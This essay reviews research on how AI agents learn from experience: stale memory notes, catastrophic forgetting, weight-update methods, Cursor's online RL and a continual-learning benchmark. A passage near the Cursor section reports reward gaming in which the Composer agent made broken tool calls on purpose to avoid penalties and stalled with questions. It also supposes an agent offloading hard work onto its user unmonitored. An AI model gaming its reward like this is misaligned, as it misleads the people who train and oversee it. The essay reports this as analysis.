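Even accurate notes become false as clients change their year-ends and tax thresholds move. If each note has a 2% chance per month of becoming false, 11% of the notes from January will be wrong after six months and 38% after two years. If the agent wrote 500 notes in January, about 57 will be wrong by July, and they will look the same as the accurate ones.

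Vector search doesn't solve this problem, because "The restaurant group closes its books in June" and "The restaurant group closes its books in December" match the question "When do the books close?" about equally well. Sorting by date helps with a simple fact like this one, but, as with the travel policy, the newer record isn't always the valid one.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) tested whether outdated notes can be worse than none. In the main experiment, an agent had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks and could use notes on what had worked before. Partway through, the correct tool changed without warning. The researchers repeated the experiment 50 times and ran a similar one in which a user's preferences changed. The table shows success rates while the old notes were wrong.

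| Memory | Tool changed | Preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every note active | 21.0% | 13.8% |
| No memory | 30.9% | 83.7% |
| Clears its memory after detecting failures | 79.6% | Not given |
| TEPA, which withdraws contradicted notes | 95.0% | 87.2% |

Zhou and colleagues call the damage "memory pollution" and measure it as the share of the no-memory score that is lost when the agent uses the notes. In the tool experiment, the score fell from 30.9 without the notes to 21.0 with them, a relative loss of 32%.

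They also derive a condition for when this happens. Let ξ be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated note, η the chance that it follows the note, and b the benefit it gets from notes that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good when

ξη > b

If an agent retrieves an outdated note in 80% of tasks and follows it in half of those, the note causes errors in 40% of tasks. The rest of the memory would have to raise the success rate by more than 40 percentage points for memory to help overall.

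Replacing old notes with newer ones isn't always enough to correct a mistake. In the tool experiment, a memory that did this also scored 21.0%, because it saved a new note only after a success, and the agent rarely succeeded while it kept following the old note to the wrong tool. The Mt. Moon agent had a similar problem, since following its note kept it out of the cave where it would have found the mistake.

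TEPA counts how often later experience supports or contradicts each note. If s is the number of supporting cases and f the number of contradictions, it estimates the chance that the note still holds as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

and withdraws the note when this falls below 0.3, provided it has at least five observations. This rule alone would be very slow for an established note. After 20 supporting cases, it would take 49 contradictions to reach the threshold. TEPA therefore also withdraws a note when its recent success rate drops below 34%. If "recent" means the last three cases, two failures are enough. Withdrawn notes go into an archive, so the agent can restore them if the old situation comes back.

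The 95% score depends on favourable conditions. Simple programs made the choices in these two experiments, to rule out random variation in a language model's answers. A language model might have treated the old note as unreliable after two failures, or attributed the failures to other causes. Every observation also had a label showing which note it concerned. An observation such as "this client has become evasive since March" is harder to label than "restaurant group, year-end".

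When Zhou and colleagues did use a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it correctly answered 58.3% of questions about changing facts with all notes active and 89.0% with only the current ones. This supports deactivating outdated notes, since the model often failed to resolve the contradictions itself. But TEPA got only 4% on questions that required combining several facts, and none right in a much longer history. Even with outdated notes dealt with, it did no better in the preference experiment as a whole than an agent without memory, which could rely on what the user had just said.

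### How memory gets worse with use

Outdated facts are one of four problems that Zhu and colleagues group under "aging", a decline in reliability after an agent is deployed. Aging can happen even when the model's weights are frozen, because the agent's stored state keeps changing.

Compression aging occurs when details disappear as the agent summarises and rewrites its notes. In interference aging, the details remain, but the agent struggles to pick them out from similar entries. An agent with one restaurant client can easily find the right payroll figure, whereas an agent with thirty may return another restaurant's. Revision aging covers outdated values and anything the agent must work out from a series of changes, such as how many times a client has changed its year-end. Maintenance aging follows events such as a change of model or a move to a new database.

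The researchers built artificial histories of 50 to 200 sessions in six settings, including a personal assistant and a company knowledge base. They tested ten memory systems and six models in more than 400 runs. Accuracy generally fell over time, at rates that varied between systems. The agents had particular trouble with values that depended on several updates, even when the complete history was in the context window, so better notes would not fix that failure.

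Memories also lost facts when a new model took over maintaining them. Stores that the agent searched, or managed with tools, were almost unaffected by the change. A firm may therefore be safer keeping the original records and searching them than relying on a running summary that each new model rewrites.

These declines are hard to notice from outside because an agent can still give a fluent, well-organised answer when it has lost the fact the answer depends on. A human colleague who had forgotten the client's year-end would be more likely to hesitate, though people also misremember things with confidence.

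### Contradictions, sources and false lessons

Suppose the tax agent finds two notes on the limit below which the partner ignores discrepancies. One gives $600 and the other $250. The agent can't tell whether the partner changed her mind, whether the limits apply to different clients, or whether it misunderstood her. To resolve this, it needs to know who gave each figure, when, and for which client. A note should also show whether the partner said what it records or the agent inferred it, because she can confirm what she said, while an inference may be a guess.

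*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It classified 269 as dealing with retrieval and 200 with writing, but only 66 with forgetting and 27 with rollback, which means undoing the effects of a bad record. None of the 435 reported how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it takes. The survey searched specifically for work on these neglected topics, so the imbalance in the field may be even larger. The paper describes its counts as estimates rather than a census.

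Rollback is harder than deleting a wrong note because the agent has already acted on it. If a wrong note about depreciation affected nine returns, the firm has to find and correct those returns, and perhaps refile them. It can do this only if the harness recorded which notes the agent used for each return. Summaries and wiki pages based on the note also need correction, or the mistake will come back at the next consolidation.

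Other bad notes are reasonable conclusions drawn from too little experience. Suppose the agent leaves a supporting schedule out of a tax return and the tax authority accepts the return. The agent might conclude that the schedule is unnecessary, when in fact nobody looked at the return. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent can turn a single success into a procedure and then follow that procedure where it no longer fits.

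TEPA guards against this by waiting for three supporting cases before it proposes a note. That works well for tasks that come up every hour. But a lawyer's agent that handles ten cases a year might wait several years for three that raise the same question, and it couldn't use the lesson until then. A written explanation, such as the judge's reason for rejecting the damages estimate, can justify a provisional rule sooner.

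People can also plant false notes through an ordinary document or conversation, and the effects may not appear until long afterwards.

### Knowledge that notes leave out

The most basic problem with notes is that the agent has to write them before it knows what it will need. Zhu and colleagues call this the write-before-query barrier. If a client's payroll looks strange in June, an accountant may remember a $400 discrepancy from February without trying to, because the new figures remind her of the old ones. Even an agent with a complete log needs a reason to search it, and it hasn't yet seen that the two figures are connected.

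Tacit knowledge is also hard to put into words, which makes it hard to store in notes. Examples can convey some of it, since leading models learn well from labelled cases in the tests by Huang and colleagues. But an agent with a case library would still need enough cases and need to know which details to include in each one.

A strong reply to all this is that a capable model with good notes may need nothing more. The model already has general judgement from its training, so its notes only have to supply what is particular to the workplace. Similarly, an experienced accountant who joins a new firm already knows what a suspicious mileage log looks like, and with a good handover file she might be doing useful work within days. Stronger models also seem to benefit from their notes. On a set of database questions, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it, according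 to IT之家.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on how much professional skill is both specific to a particular workplace or client and hard to put into words. Notes can record local facts, and better training can supply general skill, but some know-how fits neither category, such as a sense of when a particular client is being evasive. The agent would have to reconstruct that know-how from logs and examples each time, unless a developer trained it into the weights. A firm could estimate how much this matters by giving an experienced outsider the complete notes of the accountant who knows the client best, then comparing the next tax returns that each prepares for that client.

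## Updating the model's weights from experience

If the tax agent's notes can't hold everything it has learned, its developer could train the rest into the weights. Every night, a program could use the day's returns and the partner's corrections to adjust the weights so that the agent is more likely to produce the corrected versions. The next morning, the agent could apply what it had learned without looking it up. But it would probably get worse at some of its other work because of catastrophic forgetting.

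### How new training damages old skills

A model with two weights is enough to show the cause. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the old task has inputs of 1 and 1 and a correct answer of 2. Earlier training has set both weights to 1, so the model's output is correct. The new task has inputs of 1 and 0 and a correct answer of 3, but the model outputs 1.

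Training changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the error. Since x₂ is 0 in the new task, w₂ has no influence and stays at 1. The whole correction goes into w₁, which rises from 1 to 3. The model now gets the new task right but outputs 4 on the old one.

The model could have done both tasks correctly with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. Training didn't reach these weights because the new example contains no information about the old task. A language model has billions of weights, but its skills share many of them. Training the agent on restaurant depreciation can therefore change how it handles payroll or how reliably it follows instructions.

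*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) traces the discovery of catastrophic forgetting to a 1989 paper by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it lost the first skill while learning the second.

An influential remedy, elastic weight consolidation, dates from 2017. It adds a penalty for changing weights that earlier tasks depend on:

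L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new task, and θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task. Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the old task's error is to that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the two-weight model, both weights matter equally to the old task, so F is 1 for each. If λ is also 1 and L_new is half the squared error, w₁ stops at 2. The model then outputs 2 instead of 3 on the new task and 3 instead of 2 on the old one. The penalty has halved both the forgetting and the learning. It misses the perfect solution because it treats each weight separately and doesn't account for how lowering w₂ would make up for raising w₁. A penalty that covered every pair of weights would find that solution, but a model with a billion weights has about 500 million billion pairs.

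### Replay and adapters

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. If the two-weight model alternates between the tasks, and each correction is just large enough to fix the current answer, its weights go from (3, 1) to (2, 0), then (3, 0), then (2.5, −0.5). The error halves each round, and the weights approach (3, −1).

Lin and colleagues describe replay as popular and effective but point out that the amount of old material keeps growing. If the tax agent trained every night for 125 working days and replayed all the earlier days each time, it would process 7,875 days of material instead of 125. Replaying a sample takes less compute, but the sample may leave out material for the skill that an update damages. A firm that rents its model also has no access to the original training data.

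Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights W₀ frozen and trains a small correction, or adapter:

W = W₀ + BA

A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers. If an adapter's matrix B has 16 columns and its matrix A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. A developer can remove the adapter to get the original model back. But while the adapter is attached, it can affect the model's work on any task, so it doesn't prevent forgetting. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model trained with an adapter forgets less than one whose weights are all trained, but also learns less.

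### Changing only a few memory slots

Suppose the two-weight model had a third weight whose input was 1 in the new task and 0 in the old one. Training could raise this weight from 0 to 2 without changing the others, and the model would then get both tasks right. Sparse memory finetuning is meant to find weights like this in a much larger model.

Lin and colleagues used a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced part of one layer with a memory of 1 million slots. The model uses only a tiny share of the slots for each token. To choose which slots to train, a program gives each slot i the score

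score(i) = c(i) / Σⱼ c(j) × log[(N + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) is the number of times the model used slot i on the new material. N is the number of batches in a sample of general text, 1,000 in the main experiments, and n(i) is the number of those batches on which the model used the slot. A slot that accounts for 1% of use on the new material but is also used on all 1,000 general batches scores 0, because the logarithm is 0. A slot that accounts for 0.5% of use but is used on only ten general batches scores 0.023. The program trains the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the first test, and freezes everything else.

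In this test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89% with full training and 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with sparse training. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse training as with the other two methods. In a second test with 1,824 document passages, it learned about equally well with all three methods and again forgot much less with sparse training.

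The improvement is large, but it was shown on a small model and a fairly easy kind of lesson. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can look facts up, and they would like to extend the method to skills such as programming, where looking things up helps less. Their model also had its memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already trained models and reports little forgetting. In the same study, full training taught the models little and made them much worse at mathematical word problems.

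### Training on the model's own answers

Forgetting also depends on the training examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce text that someone else wrote. If a developer trains the tax agent on returns that the accountant corrected, the agent learns her wording and layout along with the corrections, and most of the resulting change to the model is unnecessary.

In on-policy training, the model learns from its own attempts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with on-policy reinforcement learning in language models and robots. When both methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the trained model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. They argue that reinforcement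 learning forgets less because it makes some of the model's existing answers more likely, and so tends towards the solution closest to the original model.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which professional work often can't supply quickly or reliably. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, replace the reward with an expert's example. They use the same model in two roles. The teacher sees a task x and an example c of a good answer, while the student sees only the task. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token closer to the teacher's:

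L(θ) = D_KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c))

Here π(·|x, c) gives the teacher's probabilities, π_θ(·|x) gives the student's, and D_KL is the KL divergence between them. In the tax agent's case, the teacher would see the restaurant group's figures and a return that the partner had approved, while the student would see only the figures. Training changes the student's weights so that it learns to do without the example what the model could already do with the example in context.

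The researchers mainly used a model with 7 billion weights. On a test of choosing the right software tool, it solved 42% of tasks without an example and 100% with one, so the model made a good teacher when given an example. A model that learned three skills in sequence with this method kept the earlier ones, whereas a model trained with supervised fine-tuning lost each skill as soon as training moved to the next.

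They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its original training. Some test questions were directly about these facts, while others were indirect, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

| What the model received | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles themselves | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers about the articles | 80% | 80% |
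| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

The jump from 9% to 80% shows how much the form of the training data matters. Methods that use self-generated data therefore have a model rewrite new material as questions, paraphrases or worked cases. Lin and colleagues, for example, trained on many paraphrases of each fact. To learn from the partner's question about the kitchen repairs, the tax agent could invent fifty returns with unsourced estimates, correct them, and train on the results. But if it had misunderstood her, all fifty corrections would repeat the same mistake.

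The last row of the table shows that training didn't beat a good lookup. For facts an agent can find, notes are still the simpler solution.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. Its advantage grew with model size. On science questions, a 3-billion-weight model did worse with self-distillation than with supervised fine-tuning, while models with 7 and 14 billion weights did four and seven points better. This suggests that leading models might benefit more, though the researchers didn't test any. Self-distillation didn't eliminate forgetting, and the researchers left learning from ordinary user conversations for future work.

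*iSDFT* (2026) points out that plain self-distillation favours learning the new task over keeping the old ones, because it treats the teacher's answer as the complete solution, and proposes limiting the teacher's influence. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning differ little when there is only one task to learn. This result fits poorly with the gains of four and seven points, but the analysis relies on simplifying assumptions.

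### Weights that change as the model reads

In test-time training, some weights change while the model is in use. One example is Titans, a design from Google Research that the online essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes. Titans contains a small memory network M that learns to produce the value v of a piece of text from its key k. Leaving out a term that carries over recent changes, the update is roughly

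M ← (1 − α)M − η∇‖M(k) − v‖²

The model uses α to control how quickly old content fades and η to control how strongly new content changes the network. It learns to set both during its original training. If M already predicts the value well, almost nothing changes, so the network mainly stores what it predicted poorly. The network also stays the same size however long the text gets. After fine-tuning, Titans was more than 90% accurate on a reasoning test with 1 million tokens of text, but the largest version had only 760 million weights.

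Such tests measure what a model can recall from one long text. To learn on the job this way, the tax agent would need a harness that saved its memory network after each session, and a network that still worked after several hundred sessions.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea further. In an ordinary language model, attention adapts to every token, but the feedforward blocks, which hold much of the model's knowledge, don't change after training. The paper replaces these blocks with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. Blocks that update often adapt quickly but also forget quickly. The slower blocks retain some of the lost knowledge and can pass it back to the faster ones.

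They rebuilt Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights in this way and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The new models did better than ordinary in-context learning and elastic weight consolidation at sorting texts into categories that arrived in stages. In another test, models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost most of its ability to translate them. A model with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as ordinary in-context learning had done when each language was learned separately.

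A version without attention was much worse at exact recall. When it had to find the right line among many similar ones in 16,000 tokens, it scored 14.8, compared with 61.4 for an ordinary model and 60.8 for a version that kept attention. The changing blocks therefore look more useful as an addition to attention than as a replacement.

### Dividing experience between notes and weights

*Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (Bi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes HaMo, a system that combines notes with training. For each completed task, a language model writes an experience card that describes the task, the starting conditions and the strategy. HaMo stores every card in external memory, where the agent can use it immediately, but uses only some of the underlying records to update the weights.

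A program chooses these records by first finding the three most similar cards for each card. It then selects the cards that would be useful for the most other tasks without duplicating one another. Suppose card A is a close match for six tax returns, card B for five of the same six, and card C for two different ones. The program picks A and then C, because A already covers every return that B matches.

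HaMo trains an adapter on the selected records and a sample of old ones. During training, the model also sees the relevant cards. This is meant to teach it to use notes so that it doesn't have to memorise their contents.

HaMo also has an option to delete cards once the model has learned from them, but Bi and colleagues turned it off in every test they report. Their experiments therefore show how to choose what changes the weights, but not what an agent can safely remove from memory.

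The researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on three simulated environments in turn: science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Method | Science, just after training on it | Science, at the end | Household, at the end | Shopping, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.6 | 37.6 | 44.5 | 45.7 |
| Cards only | Not given | 39.4 | 47.1 | 43.4 |
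| Weights only | 54.0 | 24.6 | 69.3 | 58.7 |
| HaMo | 52.4 | 52.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 |

The weights-only version ended up worse at science than before training, while HaMo kept its full gain. But the weights-only version also lacked replay, which may account for much of the difference. Task order also mattered. When science came second, after shopping, HaMo's science score fell from 55.2 to 47.4 by the end. HaMo also learned from expert demonstrations instead of its own attempts, and Bi and colleagues list repeated runs as future work.

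The cards helped the untrained model surprisingly little. Larger models seem to make better use of notes, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on Anthropic's database questions, so they might need less of this training.

### The scale of the tests

These studies are small compared with six months in an office, both in the size of their models and in the number of updates.

| Study | What changes | Largest model | What it learned in sequence |
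|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Selected memory slots | 1.3 billion weights | 1,000 facts, or 1,824 passages |
| Behrouz and colleagues | Blocks with different update intervals | 8 billion | Up to 150 categories, or two languages |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, self-distillation | Weights, using the model's own answers | 14 billion | Three skills, with the 7-billion model |
| Bi and colleagues | An adapter, alongside notes | 14 billion | Four batches of one kind of task, or three environments with the 8-billion model |

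The longest test sequences consist of isolated facts, while tests of skills stop after a handful. A method that works for three skills in a row may still fail after a hundred. If each update erased 1% of what remained of an old ability, the agent would keep 97% of it after three updates but only 28% after 125.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, trained models on a longer sequence of 100 question-and-answer sets, one after another. The models couldn't keep earlier examples for replay and weren't told which set a test question came from. No single method preserved the old answers well. Combinations did much better, especially one that used data to anchor earlier knowledge and merged adapters into the model. Using both methods improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains. The models were still only memorising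 answers, so how well such combinations preserve professional skills is unknown.

### Sutton and Javed's proposed cure

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks forgetting is "totally curable". He and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, explain their approach in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

They would give every weight its own step size, which controls how much one example can change it. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new lesson couldn't destroy old knowledge. The network would also keep growing new units with random weights, and training would strengthen the useful ones. Sutton calls this continual backpropagation. The tiny step sizes and the new units are both necessary. In the two-weight model, a tiny step size for w₁ would protect the old task, but the model couldn't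 learn the new one until it grew a third weight that could change instead.

The evidence for a solution is weaker than Sutton's confidence suggests. He refers to a 2024 *Nature* paper on continual backpropagation. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* showed that ordinary networks gradually become worse at learning new tasks, and that reinitializing a few little-used units prevents this. But a network can stay good at learning and still forget what it learned before. In the interview, Sutton and Javed say they hope to achieve the full combination in the next couple of years, but they give no measurements of how much a model retains.

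Javed adds that the method wouldn't work on an existing model, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge. Someone would have to train a foundation model from scratch, at great expense, to find out whether it works at the scale of today's leading models.

### What makes a single workplace harder

Even a method that prevented forgetting would have trouble in the accountant's office, where there is very little to train on. The March return produced eleven comments, some of which will never come up again. Lin and colleagues warn that learning from as little as one user's message is especially risky, because repeated training on such narrow material can damage the model's general abilities.

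Comments such as "This page is too long" also identify a problem without showing the agent a better page. Self-distillation could use the final version the partner signed, but that version may also contain changes unrelated to her comment, such as a figure the client sent later. If she approved a return with a mistake in it, the agent would learn the mistake.

An agent may also memorise a lesson without being able to use it. After training on the disaster articles themselves, the model answered 37% of direct questions at least partly correctly and without saying anything false, but it got only 7% of indirect questions right. Similarly, the tax agent might say that the restaurant group now closes its books in December and still schedule the work for June.

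Separate weights for each customer are expensive to run. To write a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. When many customers share a model, the provider reads the weights once to write a token for each customer in the batch. If 64 customers each had a different model, the provider would need 64 sets of reads. It would also have to store every model. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 TB, so 1,000 customers would need 1,000 TB.

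Adapters make separate weights much cheaper to serve. If each adapter is 1% of the size of a 1 TB model, 1,000 of them take up 10 TB, and the provider can still run different users' requests through the shared weights in one batch. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that companies might pay for their own continually updated weights, since a senior engineer can cost more than $200,000 a year. The cost of serving may therefore rule out separate weights for a free chatbot but not for an agent that does an accountant's job.

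The work of testing is harder to reduce. Before release, a developer checks, for example, whether a model refuses dangerous requests and stays within its permissions. Those results apply to the weights the developer tested, and further training can change behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach a reasoning model medicine from short answers, its responses became 29% shorter and its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%.

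A provider that updated separate weights for 1,000 customers every month would have 12,000 new versions a year to test. It could automate many of the checks, but a new fault might show up only in a customer's confidential cases. A mistaken note is easier to fix because someone can read and delete it.

### Learning from millions of users

Most of these problems shrink when a provider combines feedback from a huge number of users, as Cursor does for its programming tools. Its Tab model suggests the next change as a programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

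They explain the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, its average reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor releases an updated model, collects users' reactions to it and trains again in a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The short cycle matters because this kind of reinforcement learning needs reactions to the current model, so each update makes older reactions less useful.

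The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. That makes the tool less distracting, but it is a narrower achievement than learning to write better code.

Tab is unusually easy to train because each reaction arrives within seconds and concerns one small action, which leaves almost no credit assignment problem. The volume of requests also averages out chance variation. At 400 million requests a day, a two-hour cycle covers about 33 million. Even if only one in ten led to a visible suggestion, Cursor could measure an acceptance rate of around 30% to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. A tax firm estimating a similar rate from 40 comparable returns a year would typically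 be off by about seven points.

Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from real sessions. Cursor tests every new version for unexpected damage before release, which is practical because all users share the result.

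In a comparison between versions, the share of the agent's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, but they come from a commercial product in daily use, whereas the other methods have only laboratory results.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with incorrect tool calls, so the agent began making broken calls on purpose to avoid a penalty on tasks it was likely to fail. It also put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed both patterns and changed the reward. An agent that learned from a single partner could find similar tricks, such as asking so many questions that the partner does the difficult parts herself, and there might be nobody monitoring it.

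Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work. It is also looking into versions of the model for particular organisations. Both changes would leave fewer user reactions to learn from in each update, which is closer to the accountant's situation.

Javed counts Tab and Composer as real examples of continual learning, but he objects that a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others. Pooled training favours whatever works for most people. It can teach the agent to spot a suspicious mileage log, which thousands of firms would want, but not to recognise how one client behaves when she is hiding something.

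### Retraining every month

A provider could also retrain its model at regular intervals on records of its use. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short online essay, describes a hypothetical case in which Anthropic collects successful Claude Code sessions and trains a new model on them each month. The essay predicts that this would produce very powerful programming agents that still couldn't fully automate jobs. It argues that such training improves a model's general understanding of the world, but that the model's knowledge of the current situation exists only in the context window.

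Notes can supply much of that knowledge, so monthly retraining combined with good notes would cover a lot of what the accountant learns. This combination needs no separate weights, and the provider has to test only one new model a month.

Training on customers' sessions still misses know-how that is both local and hard to write down. It is also slow, because a lesson from early January can't reach the weights until the next release, or at all if the firm's contract bars training on its data. The provider also has to decide which sessions were successful. That is easy when a program passes its tests but hard when the only evidence that a tax return was correct is that it wasn't audited.

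Even when the training data includes the firm's records, the model learns from them and everyone else's at once. If one partner wants a source for every estimate and a thousand others prefer a shorter file, the new model will tend to leave out the sources.

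## Tests of whether agents improve with experience

An agent can learn from its work by keeping notes, carrying its history in a long context or updating its weights. To test whether it does, researchers have to compare its performance with and without that experience. Most benchmarks don't allow this comparison because the agent starts afresh on every task. If a tax agent gets 80 of 100 returns right and the harness wipes its memory after each one, the score measures what the agent could already do. A score of 80 with its memory kept wouldn't be enough to show learning either, since the agent might have scored the same without it.

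A test supports a claim of learning only if the agent gets feedback during the test and then does better than a matched agent without that experience. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many benchmarks instead supply old conversations or user profiles in advance and then ask questions about them. Such benchmarks test whether an agent can look up old information and use it.

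### Measuring gain, transfer and retention

Memory gain is the agent's score minus that of a copy that loses its memory before every task. In the earlier example it was 5 points, from 75% to 80%. Whether that is a lot depends on how much room there was for improvement, so researchers often divide by it:

share gained = (A(kept) − A(wiped)) / (A(max) − A(wiped))

Here A is the average score. The tax agent could have gained at most 25 points, so its share is 20%.

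To measure transfer, researchers make the same comparison on kinds of tasks the agent hasn't seen. To measure retention, they retest the agent on an old kind of task after it has learned other things, and subtract its earlier score from the new one. They call the difference backward transfer. If the agent answered 90% of payroll questions correctly in February and 81% of equally hard ones in June, its backward transfer is −9 percentage points.

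The tasks in such a test have to share something the agent can discover. If 100 returns have nothing in common, even a perfect learner won't improve by doing them. The test also has to repeat old tasks with new numbers, or an agent that merely stored the answers will appear to have learned the skill.

### The Continual Learning Exam

More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for the *Continual Learning Exam*, which appeared in October 2026. The tasks cover 89 roles in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Each task consists of five assignments, or levels, from the same job. The agent has to pass each level to unlock the next, and later levels build on earlier ones.

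One ladder concerns Ibex, an open-source processor core (the part of a chip that carries out instructions). The agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of Ibex.

1. The team lead asks what moving to the newest version would involve. The agent lists every changed connection and finds out which bug fixes affect the team's chip.
2. A colleague asks whether one of the chip's counters can be trusted. The agent runs a test program on a simulation of the core and explains each wrong reading.
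3. The team decides to keep the old core and patch it. The agent adapts the fixes, including one that needs a signal the old core doesn't have, and repeats all its earlier tests.
4. A security architect has to approve the patched core. The agent shows which security fixes matter and keeps the earlier patches working.
5. Customers need a list of known faults in two chips already on sale, one of them with an even older core. The agent repeats its tests on that core and corrects a draft wherever the measurements disagree with it.

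The developers tested 17 combinations of 11 models and four harnesses. The models' weights stayed frozen, but each harness could keep notes and saved procedures across all 120 ladders. Each combination took the exam twice, first with one submission per level. The second time, an agent that failed was told which category of the marking scheme it had failed in and could revise its work once.

| Model and harness | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, with feedback and a revision | Full ladders, with feedback and a revision |
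|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Hermes-Agent | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, Codex | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| Median of all 17 | 20.3% | 26.7% | 8.3% |

Feedback and a revision raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

### What the exam scores can show

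The scoring makes these results look worse than the agents' work on individual levels. A failed level ends the ladder, and the levels above it also count as failed. With feedback, Opus 5 reached 378 of the 600 levels and passed 286 of those, or 76%. Each level has 27 checklist items on average, and a submission passes only if it satisfies all of them. The grader is also an AI agent, and it agreed with human graders on 96.9% of items in a sample. If it wrongly rejected 1% of correct items, it would fail about 24% of fully correct submissions with 27 items.

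The scores also don't show learning. Suppose an agent learned nothing and passed every level it reached with the same probability q. It would finish a share q⁵ of the ladders and pass

(q + q² + q³ + q⁴ + q⁵) / 5

of all levels. To finish 23.3% of the ladders, as Opus 5 did, it would need q = 0.747, and it would then pass about 45% of levels. Opus 5 passed 47.7%.

| Level | Ladders where Opus 5 passed it | Expected from a constant 74.7% | Opus 5's pass rate where it reached the level |
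|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 90 | 86% |
| 2 | 68 | 67 | 66% |
| 3 | 47 | 50 | 69% |
| 4 | 40 | 37 | 85% |
| 5 | 28 | 28 | 70% |

The last row matches because q was chosen to fit it, but the rows for levels 2 to 4 are close as well.

Opus 5's steady pass rate could hide improvement, because the later levels are harder. The average checklist grows from 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5. An agent that got each item right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 83% of first levels but only 69% of fifth levels. However, the ladders that reach level 4 are the ones that suit the agent best, which raises its pass rate there even without learning.

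A control run with the agent's memory wiped would help separate these effects. *Continual Learning Exam* describes such a run but reports no results from it. The run would measure only what carries over from one ladder to the next, because the agent's files and application records stay in place within a ladder. An agent without memories could still open the list of fixes it made at level 1.

The exam does allow a better comparison, because its developers can start an agent at any level and supply the files it needs. They could start one agent at level 5 with all the earlier files and compare it with an agent that had worked through the earlier levels. Any advantage for the second agent would come from experience that the files don't contain.

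The 5.3-point gain instead measures how much feedback and another attempt help with the same assignment. That help was limited. Opus 5 passed level 1 on 79% of ladders with one submission and 86% when it could revise. If its failures had been due to chance, a second attempt would have brought it to about 96%. The two trials were separate runs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Opus 5 often couldn't fix its work even when told which category was wrong.

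The harness made a large difference. When agents could revise, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better memory might explain the gap, but so might better tool use.

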